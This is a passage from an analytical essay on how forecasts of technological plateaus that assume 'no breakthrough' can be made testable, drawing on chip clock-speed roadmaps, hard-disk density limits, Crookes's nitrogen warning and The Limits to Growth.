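The 1999 forecast was slightly too low for 2005, so checking it that year would not have revealed a problem. Its forecast for 2011 was more than twice the actual speed, and the 2001 and 2003 editions were further off. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reports that in July 2005, eight months after the 570J came out, roadmap committee member Bob Doering of Texas Instruments called the proposed 2005 edition "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of scaling. Reviewers of finished products were more accurate. Tom's Hardware's *The Mother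 of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* described 4 GHz as a barrier that Intel could not pass without excessive heat, and noted that chipmakers were turning to two processors on one chip.

The forecasts went wrong because they assumed that voltages would keep falling. The 1999 edition forecast that clock speed would rise almost elevenfold between 1999 and 2014, from 1.25 to 13.5 GHz, while the supply voltage would fall from 1.8 to 0.6 volts. Power depends on the square of the voltage, so the power needed for a given capacitance would rise by only 20%.

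By 2001 the assumption required extreme numbers. Kahng's slides show the threshold voltage of fast transistors falling from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2013, and leakage growing a thousandfold by 2016. They also show a supply voltage of 0.7 volts in 2007, but by that year the roadmap figure had risen to 1.1 volts. At 1.1 volts, a transistor of the same capacitance uses about two and a half times as much energy each time it switches as it would at 0.7 volts.

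The roadmap's engineers knew about part of the problem. Kahng, who chaired the design group, explained in 2002 that half of the historical growth in clock speed had come from dividing the work into shorter steps, and that this source of growth was running out. The group therefore stopped assuming that clock speeds would double every generation. In the 2005 edition, forecast clock speeds rose only as fast as the transistors improved, about 17% a year. Kahng also warned in his slides that the gains from lowering voltage were running out, but the clock forecasts did not reflect this.

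In 2007 the committee cut its forecast growth rate for clock speed to about 8% a year, to keep a chip's power below 200 watts. It also added maximum allowable power to its reasons why the old growth could not continue. Earlier editions had mentioned heat only as a reason not to divide the work into ever shorter steps. Starting from 4.7 GHz in 2007, clock speed would reach about 50 GHz in 2022 at the old rate of 17% a year, and about 14 GHz at the new rate.

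Even 14 GHz was more than twice the top of IEEE's range for 2020. The 2013 edition, whose figures Kogge reproduces, finally came close, with 5.3 GHz for 2020 and 6.2 GHz for 2024. By then the plateau had lasted nine years. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) still treats the rise in clock speeds as over, though it dates the end to 2007. The ceiling varies with how much heat a buyer will pay to remove, and some of IBM's Power processors already ran at about 5 GHz in 2014.

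One earlier scenario came much closer than the main forecasts. Kahng's slides include a line from the 2000 update, labelled "w/o innovation", in which clock speeds improve only because transistors shrink. It rises from 0.6 GHz in 1999 to 4.8 GHz in 2014, when Intel's new processor ran at 4.0 GHz, or 4.4 in bursts. The match is partly luck, because designers did innovate. They reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, about eight years earlier than in the scenario, and then the power limit stopped them. The scenario remains untested because its condition, no innovation, was not met.

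### The Red Brick Wall

The roadmap's tables used colours to show how confident the industry was of meeting each requirement. White meant that manufacturers already had a solution, and yellow meant that they knew of one but still had to develop it. Red meant that nobody knew of a solution that could be manufactured. Engineers called the red areas the "Red Brick Wall". According to ITRS, red showed "where progress might end if tangible breakthroughs are not achieved". This is a no-breakthrough condition, which the roadmap applied to one requirement at a time. Kahng also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development.

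In 1999 the committee warned that the wall could block further shrinking near 100 nanometres by 2005. In 2001 it revised the date to as early as 2003.

The insulation under the gate was a large part of the problem. It had to become thinner as transistors shrank, but electrons can tunnel through a layer only a few atoms thick. Semiconductor Digest reported that the 2001 edition marked the requirement for this layer red from 2005, at a thickness of about one nanometre, pending a better material.

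Researchers had also calculated a limit of this kind from physics. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* gives a minimum length of about 100 nanometres for the part of the transistor that the gate controls. The calculation assumed three nanometres of insulation, to avoid tunnelling, and a uniform mix of added atoms in the silicon. Engineers changed the transistor design that these assumptions described, and by 2007 the roadmap listed gates 25 nanometres long.

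Three changes did most to get the industry past the wall:

- **Strained silicon (2003).** Manufacturers stretched or squeezed the silicon crystal slightly so that current flowed through it more easily. This made transistors faster without thinner insulation.
- **New gate materials (2007).** Capacitance is proportional to k × area / thickness, where k is a property of the insulating material. A material with twice the k can be twice as thick for the same capacitance, and far fewer electrons tunnel through a thicker layer. Manufacturers replaced the old insulation with such a "high-k" material, often a compound of hafnium, and used metal for the gate.
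- **FinFETs (2011).** The current runs through a raised fin with the gate wrapped around it. The gate controls the current better than it could from above, so less leaks through when the transistor is off.

These dates come from IEEE, which also says that the roadmap's planners had clearly set out all three changes in 1998, a year before the warning. IEEE now runs the roadmap and has an interest in its reputation for foresight. If IEEE's account is right, a red mark meant that nobody yet knew how to make an idea work in a factory, not that nobody had one.

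The high-k material arrived two years after the date at which the insulation requirement turned red, but transistors kept shrinking in the meantime. Manufacturers slowed the thinning of the insulation and used strained silicon to gain speed. The target dates for smaller sizes even moved earlier. The 1999 edition called for 100 nanometres in 2005, while the 2001 edition called for 90 nanometres in 2004 and 65 in 2007, according to Semiconductor Digest (2001). IEEE expected chips with a comparable dimension of 18 nanometres to ship in 2020, under the commercial label "5 nm". If everything shrank in proportion, an area that held one transistor at 100 nanometres could hold about 30 at 18. A forecast that shrinking would stop at the insulation limit would have been wrong. Dennard later remarked that betting against Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was often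 a losing game.

The limit on insulation came from a particular material, which manufacturers could replace, but the limit on voltage came from heat. At any temperature, some electrons have enough energy to cross the barrier in a transistor that is off, and lowering the threshold voltage lets many more across. A better insulator under the gate does not prevent this. FinFETs helped by improving the gate's control, but not enough for clock speeds to start rising again at the old rate.

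### Were the numbers forecasts at all?

ITRS would object to treating the roadmap's figures as failed predictions. In 2007 it described the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus, meant to identify what the industry had to develop to stay on its historical trends. Red numbers were only warnings, and ITRS said it was a serious mistake to read them as a "road to sure implementation".

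This is a fair objection to some uses of the table above. A target can be useful even if no one meets it. Equipment suppliers need to start work years before chipmakers need their machines, so a target that proves too ambitious may harm the industry less than one that is too modest. The committee also chose some figures because they were ambitious. The 2000 update, for example, used the most aggressive of three scenarios for shrinking.

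But the organisers also presented the roadmap as a prediction. The foreword to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) states that the roadmap "predicts the main trends" for the next 15 years. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the tensions in the process. In 2007 the organisers accepted that people could reasonably base forecasts on the targets that had known solutions. They also accepted that the roadmap was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies measured themselves against it.

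The clock figures are best read as forecasts of what would happen if the industry kept meeting its targets, including the one for voltage. They failed because the industry missed the voltage target. The red marks did not include a probability that a solution would be found, so the later success does not show that the committee was wrong to make them.

### What levelled off and what kept growing

Clock speed only partly determines a processor's performance. Intel's Core i7 4790K, announced in 2014, had a standard clock speed only 5% higher than the 570J's, but it had about 1.4 billion transistors against 125 million, and four processing units, called cores. Its power rating was lower, at 88 watts against 115. Semiconductor Engineering judged that it had substantially more computing capability.

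Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, explains why chipmakers turned to more cores. Under this rule, which Borkar and Andrew Chien use in their 2011 article *The Future of Microprocessors*, a core's performance grows with the square root of its transistor count. A core with four times as many transistors is therefore only about twice as fast, while four separate cores can do up to four times the work.

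The article applies the rule to a chip with 150 million transistors for logic. Six cores of 25 million transistors each give a total output of 6, counting one such core as 1. Thirty cores of 5 million each give 30 × √(5/25), or about 13. The chip with small cores does more work in total, but each core is 45% as fast as a large one, so any single task runs more slowly. If a program cannot divide its work into parts that run at the same time, the extra cores do not help it.

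Neither design came near the thirtyfold gain per decade that the industry expected. The article therefore also considered specialised circuits, which are less flexible but can do 50 to 500 times as much work for the same energy on some tasks. Graphics processors (GPUs) follow a similar approach, running many simple cores on work that splits easily into separate parts. According to IEEE, multicore designs increased performance only moderately within the power limits, but computing with GPUs brought performance back to its historical trend and beyond.

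Kogge's comparison of the world's ten fastest supercomputers over about two decades shows the same split. After 2004 their clock speeds stopped rising, but their measured performance kept roughly doubling every year because builders added cores much faster than before.

All of this used ideas that were already known when people were forecasting 30 GHz. Kahng's account of the 2001 roadmap describes processors with several cores and notes that they save power by running at lower clock speeds and voltages. The eventual way around the limit was therefore in the same document that forecast 28.8 GHz for 2016.

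The claim that processors levelled off in 2004 is true of clock speed but false of total computation. It is partly true of the speed at which a chip runs a single sequence of instructions, which Borkar and Chien described in 2011 as having levelled off, with modest gains still to come. People running old programs that used only one core met a real plateau, but people simulating the weather on supercomputers did not. A forecaster who writes only "performance" doesn't specify which measure is meant, and forecasts about AI pretraining have the same ambiguity.

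## What counts as the excluded breakthrough

A forecaster can make a plateau forecast impossible to refute by leaving the word "breakthrough" undefined. Suppose someone says that hard disks will stop gaining capacity unless there is a breakthrough. If capacity levels off, the forecast was right. If it keeps growing, the forecaster can call whatever made it grow the breakthrough, as Hubbert's defenders could with hydraulic fracturing.

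### "Other things being equal"

Philosophers of science have the same argument about laws that hold only *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) discusses the claim that a product's price rises when demand rises and supply stays the same. The claim is false as it stands, because a natural disaster may disrupt the market, or sellers may not know that demand has risen. Nobody can list every exception, but if an economist just adds "unless something interferes", the law may not rule anything out.

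The philosopher Marc Lange argues that people trained in a science share an understanding of when its laws apply, even if they cannot write all of it down. For example, physicists know that a heated metal bar may not expand if someone is hammering on its ends. Earman and Roberts reply that a scientific community could quietly change what it counts as interference to fit new data, much as astrologers explain away failures by saying that only a qualified astrologer knows when the rules hold. They want scientists to be able to state what a law claims "in advance of testing". Forecasters who promise that experts will know a breakthrough when they see one are relying on Lange's argument, which is weakest when the experts already know whether growth continued.

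Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey defended hedged laws in another way. On their account, such a law has content if each exception is explained by a real factor that also explains something besides the law's failure. In *Other Things Being Equal*, Pietroski describes these as factors that people idealise away when they state the law. By this standard, a forecaster could not excuse a failed plateau forecast by inferring a breakthrough only from the fact that growth continued.

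Earman and Roberts's counterexample is the law that "other things being equal, all spherical objects conduct electricity". Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its thermal properties. The law therefore passes, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Plateau forecasts have the same weakness. Someone could pick a ceiling for disk capacity at random, add "without a breakthrough", and later find a real engineering advance to explain every drive that exceeded it. To prevent this, the forecaster should count something as a breakthrough only if it breaks an assumption used to calculate the ceiling.

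Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue that adding "other things being equal" to an otherwise sound claim makes it untestable. That is a good reason to list the assumptions instead, as hard disk engineers came close to doing.

### Why small magnetic grains forget

A hard disk stores data in a thin magnetic film made of tiny grains. Each grain acts as a magnet that can point in either of two opposite directions. To record a bit, the drive's head magnetises a small patch of grains. Some grains straddle the edges of the patch at random, which adds noise, so each patch needs many grains. Thompson and Best (2000), in *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, put the number at a few hundred per bit.

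Heat can flip a grain. The energy needed to flip it is KV, where V is the grain's volume and K measures how firmly the material holds its direction. The energy available from heat is on the scale of kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Kryder (2002), in *Future Magnetic Recording Technologies*, gives the typical time before a grain flips:

τ = 10⁻⁹ seconds × e^(KV/kT)

If KV/kT is 60, a grain keeps its magnetization for 3.6 billion years. At 40 it does so for 7.5 years, and at 25 for only 72 seconds. The traditional way to fit four times as many bits on a disk was to halve every dimension, including those of the grains. That divides a grain's volume by eight, so a ratio of 60 becomes 7.5 and the grain flips after about two millionths of a second. Engineers call the point at which grains become this unstable the superparamagnetic limit. *Advanced magnetic recording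 media for high-density data storage* (Fullerton, Margulies and colleagues, 2001) gives 55 as the minimum ratio for keeping data more than five years. This is higher than 40 partly because magnetic fields at the boundaries between bits make grains easier to flip.

A simplified formula for the ceiling follows. If a bit needs N grains and each covers an area A, the density is 1/(N × A). A grain's area is its volume divided by the film's thickness, t, and its volume must be at least 55kT/K. So

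maximum density = K × t / (55 × N × kT)

Engineers can raise the ceiling by choosing a material with a higher K, thickening the film or using fewer grains per bit. But a higher K makes the grains harder to write as well as harder to disturb, a thicker film blurs the boundaries between bits, and fewer grains per bit mean more noise.

In 1997 Charap, Lu and He, in *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, used computer simulations to project an upper bound of about 36 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch, or 36 Gb/in². Their abstract gives the main assumptions:

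- The drive uses longitudinal recording, in which the grains point along the surface of the disk.
- The film is thin.
- The heads available limit how hard the grains can be to flip.
- The signal has to stand out sufficiently from the noise.
- Heads can write and read bits as small as the calculation requires.

The last assumption favours higher densities, because it sets aside a problem that engineers still had to solve.

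### How engineers got past 36 gigabits

Longitudinal recording itself passed the ceiling. According to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *Assault on Storage Density of 1 Terabit per Square Inch and Beyond*, it exceeded 50 Gb/in² in products and 100 Gb/in² in the laboratory. One reason was a film with two magnetic layers separated by three atoms' thickness of ruthenium. The layers are magnetized in opposite directions, so their fields partly cancel. The film behaves as if it were thinner when the head writes and reads it, but keeps most of the volume that makes its grains stable. Fullerton and colleagues, who worked on these films at IBM, noted that the films needed no change to the head or the electronics.

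Perpendicular recording, in which the grains point up or down, removed the first assumption on the list. A soft magnetic layer under the film strengthens the head's field, so the head can write on materials with a higher K. The film can also be thicker. The first such drives went on sale in 2005, according to StorageNewsletter's *History (2005): Perpendicular Magnetic Recording Arrives* (2018), although engineers at Ampex and IBM had studied the method long before. *Perpendicular magnetic recording (PMR) in hard disk drives (HDDs)* describes almost three decades of work to implement it.

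Slides from an IEEE (2011) meeting report that grains had hardly shrunk since perpendicular drives arrived. Density kept growing, so each bit must have used fewer grains. Thompson and Best had expected better error-correcting codes, which let drives work with a weaker signal, and squarer bits, which suffer less from noise at their edges. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) shows bits going from ten times as wide as they are long at 10 Gb/in² to twice as wide at 3,000 Gb/in².

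Heat-assisted recording removed the limit set by the head's field. A laser heats a spot on the disk to more than 400°C just before writing, which makes the grains easier to flip, according to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*. Once the spot cools, the grains hold their direction firmly again, so manufacturers can use materials that no head could write on at ordinary temperatures. Kryder estimated that iron-platinum grains could be as small as 3 nanometres across, compared with about 8 for perpendicular recording.

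*As data grows, Mozaic keeps scaling with it* (Bassani, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Seagate was shipping heat-assisted drives in volume with more than 4 terabytes per disk. A disk of this size has roughly 17 square inches of recording surface across both sides, so 4 terabytes is about 1,900 Gb/in², or about 50 times the 1997 ceiling. *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025) reports 6.5 terabytes per disk in the laboratory. The table uses the same conversion for its last three densities.

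| Technique | Assumption it removed or relaxed | Density reached (Gb/in²) |
|---|---|---|
| Two coupled magnetic layers | A film that is magnetically thinner has to be physically thinner | About 100 |
| Better codes | The signal must be as clear as older electronics required | Helped throughout |
| Perpendicular recording | Grains point along the surface | About 1,100 |
| Heat-assisted recording | The head must flip grains at ordinary temperatures | About 1,900 on sale, 3,000 in the laboratory |
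| Patterned disks | A bit needs many grains | Not on sale |

Patterned disks would store each bit in a single, precisely placed magnetic island. White, Newt and Pease discussed them in *Patterned media* (1997), which appeared in the same journal issue as the 36-gigabit ceiling, but they saw no clear way to build a working system. Trantham's 2026 slides still list a low-cost manufacturing process as needing innovation.

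Forecasts about particular methods did better than forecasts about magnetic recording as a whole. Thompson and Best call the older attempts to find an ultimate limit "dismal failures". Those attempts put the limit at 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, and the best drives of 2000 reached nearly a hundred times the highest of these densities. In 2002 Kryder gave each method its own ceiling. He expected longitudinal recording to approach its limits beyond 100 gigabits per square inch, and Fuji Electric (2011) reports that it stalled just above that level. He put the limit for perpendicular recording at perhaps 1,000 gigabits per square inch, close to what it has reached. The evidence from longitudinal recording is weaker than it looks, because manufacturers had little reason to keep improving it once they could sell perpendicular drives.

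### Does a breakthrough have to be a paradigm shift?

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi separates ordinary progress from deeper change. He describes a technological paradigm as a shared pattern for solving a class of problems, built on particular scientific principles and materials, and a trajectory as the normal course of improvement within that pattern. Under this distinction, making a disk's magnetic grains smaller is progress along a trajectory, while replacing disks with memory chips is a change of paradigm.

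Perpendicular recording is harder to classify. An engineer who designs recording heads would say it replaced one approach with another, while someone choosing between disks and memory chips would see it as another improvement in disks. Thompson and Best wrote that an engineer from IBM's first disk drive project in 1956 would have no trouble understanding a drive from 2000. The same engineer could probably follow a description of a perpendicular drive, but would need more explanation of the laser in a heat-assisted one.

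Old techniques that become worth using are another borderline case. Thompson and Best judged perpendicular recording about equal to longitudinal recording at the densities of 2000, and thought the delay from switching would be fatal to a company. Five years later, the switch was worth making. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing also became important in combination, long after engineers had developed each of them. Both cases count as breakthroughs as defined here because they removed assumptions behind a calculated limit, even though neither was a sudden discovery. The definition doesn't require a change of paradigm.

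Whether the 36-gigabit ceiling was wrong depends on how the excluded breakthrough is defined. If the condition had been "no change of paradigm", the forecast would be wrong whether the paradigm is the magnetic disk or longitudinal recording. For the magnetic disk, the condition held and the ceiling was too low by a factor of about 50. For longitudinal recording, the condition held until 2005, and longitudinal drives had already passed the ceiling by then. But if the condition was that all the assumptions of 1997 would stay in place, it stopped holding early and the forecast remains untested. Kryder read the ceiling in roughly this way, as a limit "with linear scaling". AI researchers have a similar dispute about whether reasoning models were a paradigm shift.

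### Four tests for a usable condition

The disk case suggests four tests:

1. The forecaster names what would count as a breakthrough before it happens.
2. Outsiders can observe whether it has happened.
3. The condition has a date, and says whether a laboratory demonstration is enough or the product must be on sale.
4. A judge can decide whether the condition held without knowing whether the plateau came.

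The third test matters because inventions take so long to reach the market. Kryder described heat-assisted recording in detail in January 2002, but by March 2026 Seagate had been shipping it in volume for only a little over 15 months. "Heat-assisted recording has arrived" could therefore refer to dates more than twenty years apart.

Charap and colleagues' ceiling does well on the first test. It does fairly well on the second, since an engineer can take a drive apart and check which way its grains point. It fails the third because the abstract gives a density but no year. Its result on the fourth is mixed. A judge can determine the direction of the grains without knowing the drive's capacity, but "available heads" could mean the heads of 1997 or those that exist when someone checks. The number of grains per bit would be a worse condition. If grain size stays the same, that number falls whenever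 density rises, so the judge would in effect be checking the outcome.

A vaguer forecast appeared on the technology site Slashdot in 2001. *Disk Storage Limits Loom 3-5 Years From Now* reported that, according to the major manufacturers, "current technology will stop getting better" within three to five years, and that new technology would take about ten. The forecast gives dates but does not define "current technology". If the phrase means longitudinal recording, the first prediction was about right, but the second was wrong because perpendicular drives arrived in 2005. If it means all recording without heat, the first prediction was wrong, but the second was right that a replacement would not come within ten years. A defender could call both predictions correct by using the first meaning for the first prediction and the second meaning for the second.

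A version that passes all four tests might read: "If every drive on sale up to the end of 2005 uses a single magnetic layer with grains pointing along the surface, writes without heating the disk, and needs at least today's signal-to-noise ratio, then none of them will exceed 40 Gb/in²." Engineers could check the "if" part from the drives' construction and electronics, without knowing their density.

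### Naming something that does not exist yet

Critics may object that nobody can name a breakthrough in advance, since anyone who could describe it properly would already have done much of the work of inventing it. A list of known candidates would leave out the surprises that matter most.

The forecaster can state what the forecast assumes instead of naming the invention that would break it. Earman and Roberts discuss an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who asked what astronomers must assume when they predict the motions of two bodies from gravity alone. They need to exclude friction, electric and magnetic forces and, as Hempel put it, any "angelic, or diabolic influences". They can exclude all of these without listing them, along with causes nobody has thought of, by stating that the total force on each body equals the gravitational pull of the other.

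Thompson and Best show how this can work for technology. Their section on "more extreme measures" for getting past the limit covers perpendicular recording and patterned disks, but not heating the disk. Earlier in the paper, they wrote that the grains could be only as hard to flip as the materials and shape of write heads allowed. A forecaster who had included this write-head limit in the no-breakthrough condition would have covered heat-assisted recording without having heard of it.

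Forecasters can still make an assumption without noticing it. Charap and colleagues' abstract does not mention the assumption that a magnetically thinner film must be physically thinner, and coupled layers made that assumption false within a few years. Defining the condition by the quantities in the formula catches more of these surprises than listing inventions does, but it cannot catch errors in the formula itself.

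Adding assumptions also makes a forecast less informative. If every better code or slightly stronger head counts as a breakthrough, the no-breakthrough condition will almost certainly fail, and the forecast becomes little more than a projection. *The thermodynamic limits of magnetic recording* (Richter, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2012) puts the upper bound for heat-assisted recording with one grain per bit at about 20,000 Gb/in². That ceiling allows for two of the techniques that the 1997 calculation left out, so if it proves too low, far fewer inventions could count as the excluded breakthrough.

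## When a warning helps to remove the limit

A forecast that assumes no breakthrough can make a breakthrough more likely. A forecaster who announces a coming shortage gives researchers a problem to solve and investors a reason to fund the work. If the research succeeds, the forecast looks wrong even though it helped to prevent the shortage. The usual example is synthetic fertiliser, which went into production fifteen years after a chemist warned that the world was running out of land for wheat.

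The argument needs four premises:

1. People who could do something about the shortage believe the forecast, or prices rise before the shortage becomes severe.
2. Belief or higher prices bring more money and people into research.
3. More research makes a breakthrough likelier.
4. The breakthrough comes soon enough, and is big enough, to change the outcome.

If research responds in this way, publishing the forecast lowers P(no breakthrough). It doesn't change P(plateau | no breakthrough), which already assumes that none comes. A forecaster who treats the chance of a breakthrough as fixed can therefore be right about the limit and still overestimate the unconditional chance of a plateau.

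### Crookes's warning about wheat

In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes told a scientific meeting in Bristol that all civilised nations stood in "deadly peril of not having enough to eat". His *Address of the President before the British Association* reported that the number of people who lived on bread had risen from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million. Their wheat came from 163 million acres, which yielded 12.7 bushels each, or 2,070 million bushels a year. He thought farmers could add at most 100 million acres, which would yield another 1,270 million bushels.

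That made 3,340 million bushels, against an expected demand of 3,357 million in 1931. Crookes (1917) gives the deficit of 17 million bushels in a note in *The Wheat Problem*. It is only 0.5% of demand, but by then no new land would be left, and demand would still be growing.

The remaining option was to grow more wheat per acre, which required nitrogen. Wheat cannot use nitrogen gas from the air, only "fixed" nitrogen, which has combined with other elements. The largest source was sodium nitrate from the deserts of Chile. In trials at Rothamsted in England, each extra bushel took 22.86 pounds of nitrate. Raising the world's average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre would therefore take about 167 pounds an acre, or 12 million tons a year worldwide. Chile exported 1.2 million. Crookes calculated that at the higher rate the deposits would last no more than four years, even by a liberal estimate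 of their size.

He did not expect a famine, however. His forecast of a shortage from 1931 assumed that nobody would find a new source of fixed nitrogen, and he thought chemists would find one in time. He said that "it is the chemist who must come to the rescue". In the preface to his book, he called his remarks a warning rather than a prophecy.

He also named a candidate, the electric arc, which can burn nitrogen in air to form products that can be made into nitrate. From a small laboratory experiment, Crookes estimated that a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 units of electricity, which would cost £26 with steam power but no more than £5 with hydroelectricity from Niagara. Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s. a ton.

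### How chemists fixed nitrogen

Chemists developed three industrial methods within fifteen years. In Norway, Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde built arc furnaces that began commercial production in the middle of the 1900s. In Germany, Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro heated calcium carbide in nitrogen to make calcium cyanamide, which works as a fertiliser. The third method, now called the Haber-Bosch process, combines nitrogen and hydrogen directly to make ammonia:

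N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction that forms ammonia also runs in reverse. Heat speeds it up but also breaks up more of the ammonia. According to Travis (2015) in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, the chemist Fritz Haber reported a yield of 0.005% at 1,000°C and ordinary pressure, which was far too little for a factory.

Pressure helps because the reaction turns four volumes of gas into two. While the yield is small, the share of ammonia at equilibrium rises in proportion to the pressure, so it would go from 0.005% at 1 atmosphere to about 1% at 200. Also cooling the gas to 600°C raises the calculated share to 8%, but then the reaction needs a catalyst to run at a useful speed. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol made up for the low yield by removing the ammonia and sending the unused gas through again.

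In July 1909 they demonstrated this to the chemical company BASF. Its chemists ran more than two thousand tests to find a cheap catalyst and settled on iron with small amounts of other substances. Hot, pressurized hydrogen made steel vessels brittle until they burst, so the engineer and chemist Carl Bosch designed a double wall with soft iron inside and ordinary steel outside. Production began at Oppau in September 1913, at twenty tons a day.

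The arc method that Crookes had named remained small. Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, attributes 2% of the world's fixed nitrogen in 1913 to the arc, 3% to cyanamide, 37% to coke-making and 57% to natural nitrate. By 1930 the German chemical industry was making 1.2 million tons of fixed nitrogen a year. That was more than half the extra nitrogen Crookes had asked for, since his 12 million tons of nitrate would have contained about 2 million tons of nitrogen.

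### How much of this did the warning cause?

Some evidence supports the popular story. *On the brink of famine*, a history by Hydro, the company that grew out of Birkeland and Eyde's work, presents that work as an attempt to make the invention Crookes had called for. In 1905, following Crookes, the chemist Otto Witt warned in Berlin that nitrate would begin to run out by the mid-1920s. Travis reports that Birkeland, Eyde and the managing director of BASF were in the audience. But all three were already committed to the arc, so Witt's warning cannot have started their work.

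Much of the work also began before the speech. Johnson finds that people had identified South American nitrogen as a bottleneck by the 1880s. Frank and Caro began in 1895, looking for a cheaper way to make the cyanide used in extracting gold. Johnson dates BASF's arc research to 1897, although Hydro puts it after 1898. New hydroelectric stations were making electricity cheap, which gave inventors a reason to try the arc regardless of the wheat supply.

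Fear of famine had little to do with Haber's own work on ammonia. Two brothers who ran a chemical business in Vienna asked him about making it, and he first pointed out that coke works already produced it cheaply. In 1903 he tried to pass the job to the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Haber later said that he would hardly have concentrated on the problem if he hadn't believed it was economically important, but Johnson finds no special concern about nitrogen in his earlier letters. He was interested in the theory of gas reactions, and the brothers were paying him. He turned to high pressure when he repeated the experiment to defend his result against a rival, Walther Nernst, who argued that Haber's tiny yield was still larger than theory allowed.

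The First World War then expanded production more than any speech had. The British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it needed to make explosives as well as to fertilize wheat. Germany's Haber-Bosch output rose from a rate of about 8,000 tons of nitrogen a year in 1914 to 105,000 tons in 1917–18.

Crookes probably made more people aware of the problem and may have helped some inventors raise money. But the expected shortage, cheap electricity and advances in chemistry would all have existed without him, and Haber would probably have made ammonia at about the same time. The nitrogen case therefore supports the claim that scarcity attracts research more strongly than the claim that published forecasts do.

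It is also doubtful that synthetic nitrogen prevented a shortage in 1931. In 1917, Crookes reported that the average yield had reached only 13 bushels an acre. Harvests had still grown since 1898, so most of the extra wheat must have come from additional land, including parts of Canada whose prospects he had played down. Yields did improve in the 1920s. In *Machine Age Spoils a Prophecy*, Russell estimated that this added almost half a billion bushels a year, and observed that a surplus was causing farmers distress. Crookes had underestimated how much land could grow wheat, and his forecast would have been wrong about the date even without Haber's work on synthetic nitrogen.

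### The Limits to Growth

The best-known modern warning of this kind is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used a computer model to simulate world population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources up to 2100. Their "standard run" assumed no major change in the physical, economic and social relationships that had governed growth until then. In that run, industrial output peaked early in the twenty-first century as resources became costly to extract, and population fell decades later.

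*The Limits to Growth* tested the effect of new technology. It assumed twice the stock of resources, a quarter of the resource use and pollution per unit of output, and twice the crop yields. Growth still ended in collapse before 2100, because removing one limit allowed the simulated economy to grow until it reached another.

These improvements were mostly one-off steps, and their effect wears out quickly against exponential growth. If a resource would last s years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it lasts

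t = ln(1 + r × s) / r

A resource that would last 250 years at the current rate of use lasts ln(11) / 0.04, or 60 years, if use grows 4% a year along with output. Doubling the supply extends that to ln(21) / 0.04, or 76 years, a gain of only 16 years. If engineers instead reduce the amount needed per unit of output by 2% every year, use grows at about 2% and the original supply lasts ln(6) / 0.02, or 90 years. If they manage 4% every year, use stops growing and the supply lasts the full 250 years.

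A group at the University of Sussex made this objection in *Models of Doom* (1973), edited by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt. They added steady improvements in resource availability and pollution control to the model, of a per cent or two a year, and found that enough improvement postponed the collapse indefinitely. The standard run's forecast of collapse therefore depended heavily on the assumption that no such progress would occur.

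The *Limits to Growth* team objected, in a reply printed with the critique, that the Sussex group had assumed the progress it needed. They argued that new technology costs money and takes time to spread, and that nothing guarantees it will keep improving exponentially. Their 2004 update let technologies improve by up to 4% a year when the simulated world needed them, but included the investment costs and long delays. With every technology switched on, the model avoided a collapse, although rising costs reduced living standards late in the century. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about how fast technology would improve and how much it would cost.

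Comparisons with real data have not settled this. Graham Turner found in 2008 that the first thirty years had followed the standard run closely. Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison found a better match with two other runs, one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. The runs differ much less during growth than afterward, so early data are weak evidence about the peak. Cavallo's refits of early American oil production had the same problem.

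### What higher prices do to research

The Sussex group added progress by hand, but economists have measured how much progress scarcity produces. Induced innovation is the idea that when the price of something rises, people invent ways to use less of it. Popp (2002) tested this in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, using American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil shocks of the 1970s. He measured how the share of patents that went to energy technologies varied with energy prices, controlling for how much useful knowledge inventors already had. He estimated that knowledge from how often later patents cited earlier ones.

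Energy prices and existing knowledge both had strong effects on energy patenting. A 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by about 3.5% (a long-run elasticity of about 0.35), and more than half of the response came within five years.

Other estimates vary. ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019) cites a study finding that a 10% rise in fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10% and reduced innovation in dirty technologies by 6%. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, estimate that raising the price of natural gas by the social cost of carbon (the estimated damage from carbon emissions) would increase clean patenting by about a third. They also find that very few inventors patent both clean and dirty energy technologies, which suggests that researchers do not easily switch fields when prices change.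 Newell and colleagues (1999), who studied air conditioners in old Sears catalogues, had a less encouraging result. According to *Environmental Policy in the Presence*, they found that energy prices changed the direction of innovation in many products but not its overall rate.

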